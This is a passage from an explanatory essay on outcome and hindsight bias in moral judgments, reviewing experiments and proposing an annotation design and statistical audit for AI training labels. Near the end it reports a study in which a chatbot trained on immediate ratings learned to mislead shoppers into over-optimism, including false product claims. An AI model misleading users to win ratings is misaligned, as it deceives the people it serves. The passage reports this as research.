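Reading the second ending did not significantly change the average blame rating across the two groups. If the gap halves while the average stays the same, people must be blaming the unlucky farmer less and the lucky one more. That fits Nobes and colleagues' suggestion that readers who see only a harmless ending overlook a danger. A developer using this remedy should probably expect harsher labels for lucky people as well as gentler ones for unlucky people.

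The result for blame is less secure than the one for punishment. In this experiment, the reduction in the effect on punishment was significant (p = 0.003), but the reduction for blame narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.066). Kneer and Skoczeń had also preregistered the dry season and the flood as separate studies, so the people who read each ending may have differed in other ways. Such differences could distort the size of the outcome effect, but they matter less for the reduction because they would be present with or without the second ending.

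### Giving raters an expert's figure

In Experiment 5, 169 people read that Ms. Russel's decision had gone to court, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The story's ending then had no significant effect on their ratings of probability, recklessness or negligence.

The outcome still affected blame (effect size 0.38) and punishment (0.63). If the blame ratings were as spread out as before, 0.38 is about 0.7 of a point on the seven-point scale, compared with about 1.3 points without the expert. As in the bypass experiments, stating the risk reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The pattern was the same for the driver story in Experiment 10, but the improvement was smaller.

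The estimated effect on negligence was 0.28, which was not significant. With 169 participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 0.6, so the result does not rule out an effect.

More than half of the participants put the objective probability of a flood above the 5% they had just read. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as a sign that the remedy would work better if the figure were more noticeable. Some participants may have noticed the figure but not believed it, since the river had flooded two years earlier. Others may have meant to answer 5% but set the slider too high, as Kneer and Skoczeń elsewhere describe it as hard to set precisely.

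The court case may also have narrowed the gap. Everyone read about it, so in the version without a flood, the farmer ended up in court over a disaster that never happened. People who read that version may have wondered what she had done to deserve that, and blamed her more.

### Comparing the three

Kneer and Skoczeń also pooled the two stories and compared each remedy with the ordinary version, in which people read one ending with no remedy. The p-values below are for the reduction in the ending's effect.

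| Rating | Estimate the risk first | Read the other ending too | Read an expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective probability | 0.140 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Subjective probability | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Recklessness | 0.124 | 0.536 | 0.048 |
| Negligence | 0.101 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Blame | 0.337 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Punishment | 0.015 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |

According to the paper's text, the second ending reduced the effect on every rating, but the figure for recklessness contradicts this. The discrepancy matters little, because the ending had a small effect on recklessness ratings to begin with.

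Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the expert's figure worked best, but for moral labels the second ending did at least as well. It left a smaller outcome effect on punishment in both stories and on blame in one. Nobody has randomly assigned people to one remedy or the other, so it is uncertain which works better.

Side-by-side ratings are another benchmark. People who compared the two farmers still showed effects of 0.49 on blame and 0.63 on punishment. The second ending and the expert's figure reduced the effects to about the same level or slightly lower among people who judged only one farmer. A developer who wants labels that match raters' considered opinions may need little more than these methods, but none of them eliminated the ending's influence on blame in the farm story.

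### Warning people about hindsight

Warning raters not to judge by outcomes would be the easiest remedy, since it requires no extra facts about each story. But seven of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes should not count and counted them anyway, so a warning may not be enough.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested one on 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. Employing one through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. The instructions used a standard legal test of negligence, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

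$100,000 < yearly chance of a flood × $1,000,000

The operator is therefore worth hiring if the chance is above 10%, and the students had only to supply the probability.

One group of 25 students heard a planning meeting held before the city had decided whether to hire the operator, and six of them (24%) would have hired one. A second group of 26 heard nearly identical testimony at a trial, after a runaway barge and blocks of ice had caught under the bridge and flooded a bakery. Fifteen of them (58%) held the city liable for not hiring an operator.

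The third group heard the trial with warnings about hindsight. Before the witnesses spoke, the judge told these students to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end he reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of other ways things might have gone. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine there had been no flood. Fourteen of the 25 (56%) still held the city liable.

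The groups are too small to show that such warnings are useless. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a reduction of 29 percentage points to an increase of 25. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that students may have missed the warning in a long recording, or heard it but not followed it. In earlier experiments where considering alternatives did help, people had to state why things could have turned out differently.

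The students' estimates raise a problem for any method that relies on asking people about risk. Fourteen students chose 5% and 11 chose 15%, which are on opposite sides of the cutoff. Some may have decided first whether the city was to blame and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski admit that they cannot rule this out from their data, though they doubt that it explains the difference between the groups.

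*I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) argues that warnings fail because they come after people have already absorbed the story. In its experiment, 132 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one of two short legal cases. In one, a student with a fake gun jumps out at his roommate as a prank, and the roommate's elderly grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, a supporter kills two politicians after an inflammatory speech. Before the case, half of the participants read a warning that people overestimate the chance of things they know have happened, and that they should read the facts "as someone who does not know the outcome". Participants who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who did not.

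The 14-point difference is encouraging, but Conklin did not ask anyone to estimate the risk without knowing about the injury, so it is unclear whether the warning brought estimates closer to the right answer or pushed them below it. People who have just read that estimates like theirs run too high have an obvious reason to give a lower number, whatever they believe.

Timing may not be the whole explanation either. Kamin and Rachlinski's judge gave the first part of the warning before the testimony, though after describing the flood. Conklin's participants learned from the warning itself that an injury had occurred, before they read the case.

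The wording could matter more. Conklin describes a 2002 experiment by Clarkson and colleagues in which mock jurors judged an auditor. Explaining hindsight bias to the jurors made no difference, but a longer version of the explanation reduced the bias. It listed things the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and called it "inappropriate and unfair" to use them. The longer version gave jurors a standard to apply, rather than only telling them about a common mistake.

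Training is a more thorough remedy than a warning, but its average benefit is modest. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of teaching students to resist various cognitive biases, and found an average improvement of 0.26 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. Even if a lesson on outcome bias worked that well on annotators, it would have a smaller effect than the second ending did in the farm story.

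### Lawyers and judges

Developers sometimes hire specialists as annotators, hoping they will judge more carefully than crowd workers. Evidence from law gives little reason to expect that using specialists will remove outcome effects.

The two studies by Strohmaier and colleagues tested people who investigate failed companies. The researchers work in the Netherlands but recruited through a European association of insolvency specialists for the first study and a worldwide one for the second. Insolvency lawyers were the largest group. Only 49 of the 727 participants in the first study and 24 of the 1,002 in the second were judges, so the results are weak evidence about judges in particular.

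In the case used in *Making sense of business failure* (Strohmaier, 2020), a car-parts company in trouble hires a new chief executive, and shareholders are sceptical of his rescue plan because it is so risky. In the first study, some participants read no further, while the others learned that the company had gone bankrupt and that employees had lost their jobs and small shareholders their savings. On an 11-point scale from very bad to very good, those who read no further rated the plan 7.17 and those who learned of the bankruptcy rated it 5.81.

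The second group also put the earlier chance of bankruptcy slightly higher (52% compared with 48%), although they were told in the question to ignore what they knew. They also held the chief executive somewhat more responsible.

The second study added a happy ending, in which the plan saves the company. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the plan 5.47 after a rescue, 4.37 with no ending and 3.54 after a bankruptcy. The bypass experiments did not show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. In this study both happened, and the good ending changed ratings at least as much as the bad one. A developer who corrected only the labels on stories that end badly would leave about half of this effect uncorrected.

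The gap between the good and bad endings works out to a d of about 1.6, larger than the 1.10 for online workers who judged the physician. This does not show that lawyers are more biased than crowd workers, because the physician's case stated the odds and the lawyers' case did not. For the lawyers, the plan's success or failure was therefore some evidence of how good it had been.

The second study found no effect on legal responsibility, but this may not reflect professional restraint, because both groups were judging the same ending. Before answering that question, people in the no-ending group read a description of the bankruptcy and were asked how responsible the chief executive would be if it happened. Their answers were almost identical to those of people who knew the company had failed (3.28 and 3.32 out of 7).

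Neither study included laypeople, so neither can show whether expertise reduces the effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. Strohmaier and colleagues cite that analysis as finding no apparent difference between experts and non-experts. The effect among their own participants was below that average in the first study (0.20) and above it in the second (about 0.49). Some studies of judges give more reason for hope. In one from 2005, judges ignored what a police search had found when deciding whether the police had been entitled to carry it out.

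The size of the bias depends partly on who the raters are. In both studies, knowing about the bankruptcy lowered ratings of the plan almost twice as much among people who believed strongly in free will as among those who did not. Strohmaier suggests that strong believers have a greater urge to punish. A developer could select annotators with a weaker belief in free will, but an effect of 0.33 would remain, and the panel would no longer represent the people whose moral views it was meant to capture.

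### Auditors who rate their staff

Auditors are a closer match for annotators, because they regularly rate other people's conduct at work. They check companies' accounts, and their profession expects them to investigate anything that looks wrong, even though most such investigations take time and some find nothing.

Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 89 senior auditors to evaluate Sam, a junior colleague. Sam notices that a division's revenue has grown by 7% while its workforce and floor space have each shrunk by about 20%. He does extra testing and goes well over budget. In one version he discovers that the division has been recording revenue too early. In the other he finds the innocent explanation that the division has moved some of its operations overseas.

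On a scale from −5 (below expectations) to 5 (above expectations), the seniors gave Sam 3.26 when he found an error and 1.65 when he did not, a d of about 0.97. Brazel and colleagues describe the lower score as a penalty, though it is still above the midpoint, which means that he met expectations. They had asked about his overall performance, and some seniors may reasonably think that finding an error is part of performing well. The result is clearly a bias only if the firm means to reward good judgment regardless of what the auditor finds. Regulators would like firms to do this, because auditors who expect lower marks for checks that find nothing may stop making them.

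Brazel and colleagues hoped to reduce the gap by reminding the seniors why Sam had gone over budget. For about half of them, the budget file contained a note describing the mismatch in the figures, the professional standards that called for a closer look, and the tests Sam had done. The gap was 1.54 points without the note and 1.68 with it. The note may have made seniors who read about a fruitless search a little more willing to see the extra hours as normal, but it did not improve the score they gave him.

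A 2016 experiment, which this one repeated, had tried two other remedies. In one, Sam consulted his supervisor more often, and in the other, the client's audit committee gave the team more support. Neither helped. The seniors in the later study had done more staff evaluations than the participants in the 2016 one, an average of eight compared with three, but the effect was no smaller. This compares two separate samples, but it gives no sign that practice at rating people solves the problem.

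Sam's note failed even though it made it clearer that he had good reasons. A sentence about checking the ladder makes Maria's reasons clearer in much the same way, so stories like hers may fail too. Giving raters the reasons for a decision may stop them from inferring carelessness, but they can still let the result influence their judgment.

### From one story to hundreds

Most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants were much like annotators, in that they were online workers who judged short written stories. The main difference is that in the tests of remedies each participant saw only one case, while an annotator may judge hundreds.

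Repetition could help, since an annotator who reads many stories about accidents may notice how often the ending depends on luck and settle on a rule for dealing with it. But repetition could also weaken a remedy. Annotators who find a second ending striking the first time may skip it by the two-hundredth story. None of these experiments followed raters through a long session, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

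The remedies work only on people who read them, so inattention is a particular concern. In the three farm experiments on remedies, Kneer and Skoczeń recruited 833 people and removed about a fifth of them for rushing, failing a check or not being native speakers of English. Strohmaier and colleagues dropped 15% of their professionals for reading the case too quickly. Labelling projects screen people too, but an annotator who passes a check in the first hour may be skimming by the fourth. So the effects in the table are probably closer to the best a developer could expect than to the average.

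The questions also differ. The expert's figure may have worked partly because Kneer and Skoczeń's participants had to give their own answer based on it before they rated blame. An annotator who reads "5%" and then answers only a question about blame might give the number little thought.

The tests of these remedies also used two stories about physical accidents, where the risk is easy to quantify. Many moral stories are about insults, broken promises or family quarrels, and no expert can state the chance that a friend will take offence at a joke. A writer can invent a second ending for almost any of these stories, but nobody has measured whether this has the same effect when the harm is hurt feelings rather than death.

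## A labelling task that separates conduct from its ending

In every remedy Kneer and Skoczeń tried, people already knew the outcome when they rated blame. A developer designing a labelling task can instead collect the rating before the annotator learns the outcome, and ask about the outcome afterwards. Researchers have tested several parts of this procedure, but the whole procedure appears to be untested.

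### A nurse with one free bed

Suppose annotators read this story, in which the risks are invented.

> Leila is the triage nurse in a busy emergency department, and one bed is free. A 70-year-old woman has chest pain and low blood pressure. Mr Novak, who is 45, has had a headache since the afternoon. Leila checks his pulse, blood pressure, speech, eyesight and grip, and finds nothing abnormal. She knows from the department's records that about 1 in 500 patients like Mr Novak become seriously ill while they wait, compared with about 1 in 10 patients like the woman. Leila gives the woman the bed and asks Mr Novak to wait and to call her if his headache gets worse.

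The story stops when Leila makes her choice. If she had also promised to look at Mr Novak again after half an hour and then forgotten, that would be a separate piece of conduct, with its own stopping point and its own rating.

The story includes both risks because Leila had to choose between two patients. An annotator who knew only the risk to Mr Novak could not tell what she would have given up by putting him in the bed.

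Annotators answer the first two questions below before they learn the ending, and the rest afterwards.

| When | Question | Answer | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Out of 500 patients like Mr Novak, about how many become seriously ill while they wait? | A number | `risk_check` |
| Before | Judging by what Leila knew when she chose, how blameworthy is she for asking Mr Novak to wait? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | `conduct` |
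| After | How serious was the harm to Mr Novak? | 1 (no harm) to 7 (extremely serious) | `harm` |
| After | What, if anything, should Leila do for Mr Novak now? | Nothing, explain, apologise, other | `repair_nurse` |
| After | What, if anything, should the hospital do for him? | Nothing, explain, apologise, pay compensation | `repair_hospital` |
| After | How much punishment does Leila deserve for asking Mr Novak to wait? | 1 (none) to 7 (very severe) | `punishment` |

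The blame and punishment questions follow Kneer and Skoczeń's wording, which ties each rating to a particular act. The task also asks about risk because many of their participants gave a higher figure than the expert's, and an annotator who types "1" has at least noticed the expert's figure.

Once the annotator submits the conduct rating, the software locks it and shows one of two endings. In one, a doctor sees Mr Novak two hours later, diagnoses a tension headache and sends him home. In the other, Mr Novak collapses after 40 minutes with bleeding in the brain and loses the use of his right arm.

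Dror et al. (2015) proposed a similar rule for forensic science. Examiners would analyse the evidence from a crime before seeing the reference material they will compare it with, and laboratories would restrict what examiners may change afterwards. A moral labelling task can be stricter and forbid any change to the original rating. Annotators who realise that they misread the story can enter a new rating and a reason in a separate field.

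Annotators should answer every follow-up question, regardless of their rating or which ending they read. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that when one answer brings extra work, such as a justification, annotators are likely to notice and may start to avoid that answer. If only ratings above 4 led to the question about punishment, some people would learn to answer 4. The list of questions should also stay short. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which covers crowdsourced fact-checking, a standard test of reflective thinking had no link to the quality of workers' judgments and could distract them from the task.

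It is safer to collect the conduct ratings for a whole batch of stories before revealing any endings. Otherwise an annotator who has just read about several disasters may expect another in the next story. A developer with the budget could have different people answer the questions about results, so that nobody adjusts a punishment rating to match their own earlier blame rating.

Besides the answers, the dataset needs the exact text shown before and after the cut, the source of the risk figures, and identifiers for the ending and the annotator. It should also record each story's position in the session, when the annotator submitted the conduct rating, and when they saw the ending. Those times let anyone check that the rating came first.

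The finished model will probably receive whole stories, including their endings, so the developer can attach the locked conduct rating to both versions of Leila's story in the training data. This can teach the model that the ending doesn't change how the conduct should be rated. Training only on stories without endings would leave in place any outcome bias the model had already learned from ordinary text.

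### Why showing the ending late is not enough

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, compared hiding information with delaying it in criminal risk assessment. The 308 participants, most of whom had no experience of such assessments, applied a standard scoring tool to a fictional man sentenced to four years in prison for rape. His age and criminal record gave him a below-average risk of reoffending.

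One group read only the facts the tool required. A second group also read details the tool does not use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, before working out the score. A third group read those details after scoring him but before making their own final assessment. Everyone then decided whether to depart from the score.

| When participants read the extra details | Share who departed from the score |
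|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After scoring | 72% |
| Before scoring | 76% |

Nearly all the departures were upward, and more than half of those who read the extra details cited them as a reason for raising the risk. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if the delay had no benefit as if it had one, but the ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had applied the tool incorrectly.

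The details were not endings, and some might reasonably bear on a person's risk even though the tool doesn't use them. But the experiment helps explain why asking for an early estimate did so little for readers of the flooded-farm story. In both cases, people committed to a number, then learned something new, and only then gave the judgment that counted. In Leila's task, the judgment that counts is locked before annotators learn anything new, so they are like the group who never read the details.

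Hiding information does not stop people from applying their general beliefs. Almost half of that group still departed from the score, often for general reasons such as a belief that sexual offenders commonly reoffend. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* describes withholding information as intuitively the most effective protection against its influence, but an annotator who distrusts hospitals will bring that distrust to Leila's story whether or not they see the ending.

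The evidence for the different steps varies a good deal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Hide the ending until after the conduct rating | Tested with other kinds of information; for endings, it follows from the fact that people cannot react to what they do not know |
| State the risk | Tested on blame and punishment, where it reduced the effect of the ending without removing it |
| Have annotators repeat the risk | Inferred |
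| Lock the conduct rating | Proposed in forensic science; inferred for moral labels |
| Rate a whole batch before revealing endings | Inferred |
| Ask separately about blame and punishment | Tested: endings affect the answers differently |
| Ask separately about harm and repair | Inferred |
| Give everyone the same follow-up questions | Inferred from research on surveys and annotation |
| Train on both endings with one conduct label | Inferred |

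### Clues to a hidden ending

Annotators can often guess an ending they haven't read. A title such as "The night my husband collapsed" gives it away. Tone can hint at it, as when Leila "barely glanced" at Mr Novak or he had "only" a headache. Other people's reactions, such as the friend's disapproval in the story about the salesperson, can also hint at it. If a colleague asks Leila the next morning why she made Mr Novak wait, that question does not belong in the part of the story that annotators read first.

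The story's existence is also a clue to its ending, because people seldom write about a patient who waited two hours and went home. Suppose they are a hundred times as likely to write about a wait that ended in disaster. The odds of disaster in a written story are then 100 to 499, a probability of about 17%. A reader could accept the stated risk of 1 in 500 and still reasonably think this story much more likely than that to end badly.

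*Investigators are human too* examines how people judge patient-safety incidents. Participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse, but they rated the incidents as about equally avoidable, roughly 4 out of 5, regardless of severity. The paper suggests hindsight bias as a possible reason for the high ratings. Participants also knew that each case was an "incident", which may have been enough to make it look avoidable.

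Developers can limit these clues by having someone write the first part of each story before anyone chooses its ending. They can also include many stories in which nothing goes wrong and tell annotators roughly how many there are. To check for remaining clues, they can ask a separate group how likely each story is to end badly. If a story gives the risk as 1 in 500 and people answer 20%, something in the wording or setting is making them expect harm.

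*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) covers some of this with 12 questions adapted from a checklist for business decisions. Three apply directly to Leila's story: whether annotators can see other people's evaluations, whether some detail stands out too much, and whether irrelevant information could sway them. None of the 12 mentions outcome bias or hindsight bias, so a developer who relies on the list alone could miss both. Draws and colleagues say the list is probably incomplete and invite additions.

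Researchers who applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers published between 2018 and 2020 judged that a conspicuous detail could have influenced the workers in 93% of the papers. Only eight of the papers discussed any cognitive bias.

Draws and colleagues also recommend running a small pilot, changing the task and measuring again. In their pilot, workers rated the viewpoint of web pages on questions such as whether zoos should exist. The ratings correlated with workers' personal opinions (0.27) and with the first rating each worker gave (0.31). The researchers then chose pages with clearer viewpoints and recruited workers with better records. Both correlations fell to around zero, and a measure of agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79.

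The second round had only 56 workers, so it could have missed modest correlations. Copying the remedy would also be a mistake for moral data, because a developer who dropped every ambiguous story would get consistent labels for cases that hardly anyone finds difficult and no labels for the difficult ones.

### Measuring the effect in existing labels

Most datasets already have labels from people who read the endings. To find out how much the endings affected the labels, a developer can take a sample of stories, write the opposite ending for each, and give the two versions to different annotators.

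van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, ran an experiment that could serve as a model. They wrote six cases in which a trainee doctor settles on one diagnosis without considering another. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia and never tests for a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot. Each of 62 supervisors scored all six cases, three with good endings and three with bad ones, and nobody saw both versions of the same case.

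Scores averaged 6.26 out of 10 after good endings and 5.25 after bad ones. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the ending moved the average from a pass to a fail. The trainee made a real oversight in both versions, and a bad ending may have helped supervisors notice it. That would explain the gap, but the oversight was equally serious when the patient recovered.

The supervisors' written comments would not have revealed the problem. About 97% of the points in them concerned the trainee's reasoning and almost none concerned the result, yet the supervisors made 31% more criticisms after a bad ending. Scoring the trainee again after writing the comments made no difference. A developer who checks for outcome bias by reading annotators' explanations will probably find sensible remarks about conduct and miss the bias.

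An audit of moral labels should add a version with no ending, since comparing only good and bad endings cannot show which labels are off. It should also collect fresh ratings for every version, because the original annotators may have differed from the new ones in other ways. The estimate of β, the number of points that a bad ending adds to blame, is then

β̂ = average blame after bad endings − average blame after good endings

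and its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have shifted it, is

SE = s × √(2 ÷ n)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of ratings for each ending. Suppose that blame averages 2.3 after good endings, 2.5 with no ending and 2.9 after bad endings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and 175 ratings of each version. Then β̂ is 0.6 and its standard error is 0.16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.91. The good endings seem to have lowered blame by 0.2, but with the same standard error, that could easily be chance.

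The number of ratings a developer needs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, the rule is

n per ending ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| Effect to detect (d) | Ratings per ending | Total for two endings | Total with a no-ending version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 | 1,179 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | 525 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 189 |
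| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

With a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.3 is a shift of 0.45 points. The supervisors in Rotterdam scored 372 cases in all, close to the 350 in the table.

The rule applies when every rating comes from a different person. If each annotator rates ten stories, the number of ratings needed depends on how the endings are assigned, because some annotators will be harsh throughout and others lenient. Suppose two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If each annotator sees only one kind of ending, the audit needs about 980 ratings instead of 350, because a few harsh people in one group could look like an effect of the ending. If each annotator sees five good endings and five bad ones, as in the Rotterdam design, their harshness cancels out and about 280 ratings are enough. The analysis also has to account for repeated ratings by the same person, for instance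 by averaging each person's ratings before comparing them, as van Sassen and colleagues did.

The audit also needs a range of stories, because ratings of Leila alone would show only how endings affect judgments of Leila. If β varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, an audit of 350 ratings spread over 20 stories has about a 69% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.45 points across all such stories. The chance would be 80% if β were the same in every story.

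An audit that finds no bias does not prove that the labels are unbiased. With 350 ratings, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a shift of 0.3 points in either direction. Draws and colleagues advise setting a threshold before collecting the data and using several tests, because each one only approximates the bias.

### Correcting labels by subtraction

Once a developer has an estimate, the simplest correction is

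corrected label = original label − β̂ × b

where b is again 1 after a bad ending and 0 otherwise. In the example above, a story with a bad ending and a blame label of 3.5 would become 2.9. If the audit included a version with no ending, the developer could instead subtract 0.4 from stories that end badly and add 0.2 to those that end well.

This correction takes little effort, but it passes on any error in the estimate. If the true β is 0.3, subtracting 0.6 makes every corrected label too lenient by 0.3. A single correction also treats all annotators alike. *In Crowd Veritas* reports that very self-confident fact-checkers are more biased on average, and if the same is true of moral ratings, the correction would be too small for them. The developer would also need the individual votes, because a number can't be subtracted from a stored majority verdict such as "wrong".

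The method does the most damage when endings are evidence of how careful someone was. In a hypothetical dataset, half the nurses are careful and deserve a blame rating of 2, while the other half are careless and deserve a 5. Patients are harmed in 10% of the stories about careful nurses and 40% of the stories about careless nurses. The annotators ignore the endings and give every nurse the deserved rating.

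| Ending | Share of nurses who were careless | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 3.2 |
| Bad | 80% | 4.4 |

A developer who skipped the audit and compared stories that ended well with stories that ended badly would find a gap of 1.2 points and mistake it for bias. Correcting for that gap would lower the label for a careless nurse whose patient died from 5 to 3.8, while an equally careless nurse whose patient recovered would keep a 5. Swapping the endings of the same stories avoids this error because the nurse's conduct is identical in both versions.

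Swapping doesn't help if the stories leave out how careful the nurse was. A reader who knew these proportions and reasoned correctly would guess 3.2 after a good ending and 4.4 after a bad one. The audit would again show a gap of 1.2 points, but this gap would come from a sound inference, and subtracting it would discard the only evidence the reader had about the nurse's care. The correction is safe only for stories that describe both the care and the risk. If a story omits either, it is better to add the missing details and collect new labels.

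### What hiding the ending costs

Writing such stories takes longer than copying them from a forum because someone has to find the risk figures. Many stories, such as one about a joke that offends a friend, have no such figures. The writer can still describe what the joker knew, for instance that the friend had laughed at a similar joke the week before.

Cutting a story can also remove information that annotators need. Suppose an inquiry after Mr Novak's collapse finds that he had slurred his words when he spoke to Leila. She could observe this at the time, but the reader learns about it only from the ending. The developer should move that fact before the cut and leave the collapse after it. This takes judgment, and editors might disagree about what Leila could have noticed.

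Some questions depend on the outcome, such as what the hospital owes Mr Novak or how a jury is likely to react. The locked conduct rating is the wrong label for these questions, which is one reason to store the other answers separately.

Van Sassen and colleagues argue that withholding outcomes from supervisors is neither feasible nor desirable in everyday medicine. Supervisors criticised more after a bad outcome, and 88% of their criticisms were specific, compared with 44% of their praise, so trainees may learn more from a case that went wrong. This is a good reason to discuss outcomes with trainees, but a weaker one for letting outcomes affect a score. Van Sassen and colleagues recommend separating the discussion from the scoring.

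### When feedback after the outcome is better

Liang and colleagues present the strongest evidence against collecting ratings early. They argue that someone who rates advice before seeing the result is rating their own forecast of that result, and that the chatbot giving the advice can influence this forecast. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making customers too optimistic.

In the shopping study, people rated the chatbots at the end of the conversation, giving an average of 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained on feedback given after the outcome. Once the buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs, the first chatbot's average fell to 2.65 and the second's was 3.71.

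Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because training on real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful. The chatbot's claims do not affect how a purchase turns out in the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulation did not have to be very good. On their scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot scored −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback, 0.18 when a large model simulated the outcomes, and 0.12 when a much smaller one did.

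The same objection could apply to moral labels when the person being judged tells the story. If Leila wrote the account herself, she could leave out Mr Novak's slurred speech, and annotators who rated her before learning of his collapse would have no reason to doubt her. On a forum like r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe their own conduct, the ending may be the only part they find hard to disguise.

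The shopping study showed that hindsight helps when the ending reveals something about the conduct that the rater could not otherwise know. Hindsight also helps when the rating is supposed to measure results, and advice is good partly because it gets people what they need. Luck played no part in the study, because each product's features were fixed before anyone asked about them.

| Case | What the ending adds | Should it affect the conduct rating? |
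|---|---|---|
| A chatbot claims that a television has 8K resolution, and it does not | The claim was false | Yes |
| Mr Novak collapses, and the story describes Leila's checks and the risk | Nothing about her choice | No |
| Mr Novak collapses, and the story omits her checks | Some evidence about how well she checked | Somewhat, but describing the checks is better |
| An inquiry finds that Mr Novak had slurred his words | A warning sign that Leila could have noticed | Yes, but the fact belongs before the cut |

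How advice turns out can also depend on luck. If a chatbot recommends a sensible investment that happens to lose money, feedback based on that one result would teach it that the advice was bad. Liang and colleagues' method targets the average result over many simulated outcomes, so good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. A moral dataset normally has only the author's one ending. If an annotator saw 500 simulated endings to Leila's story, about one would involve a collapse and the other 499 no serious harm to the patient, which is the same information as the risk stated before the cut.
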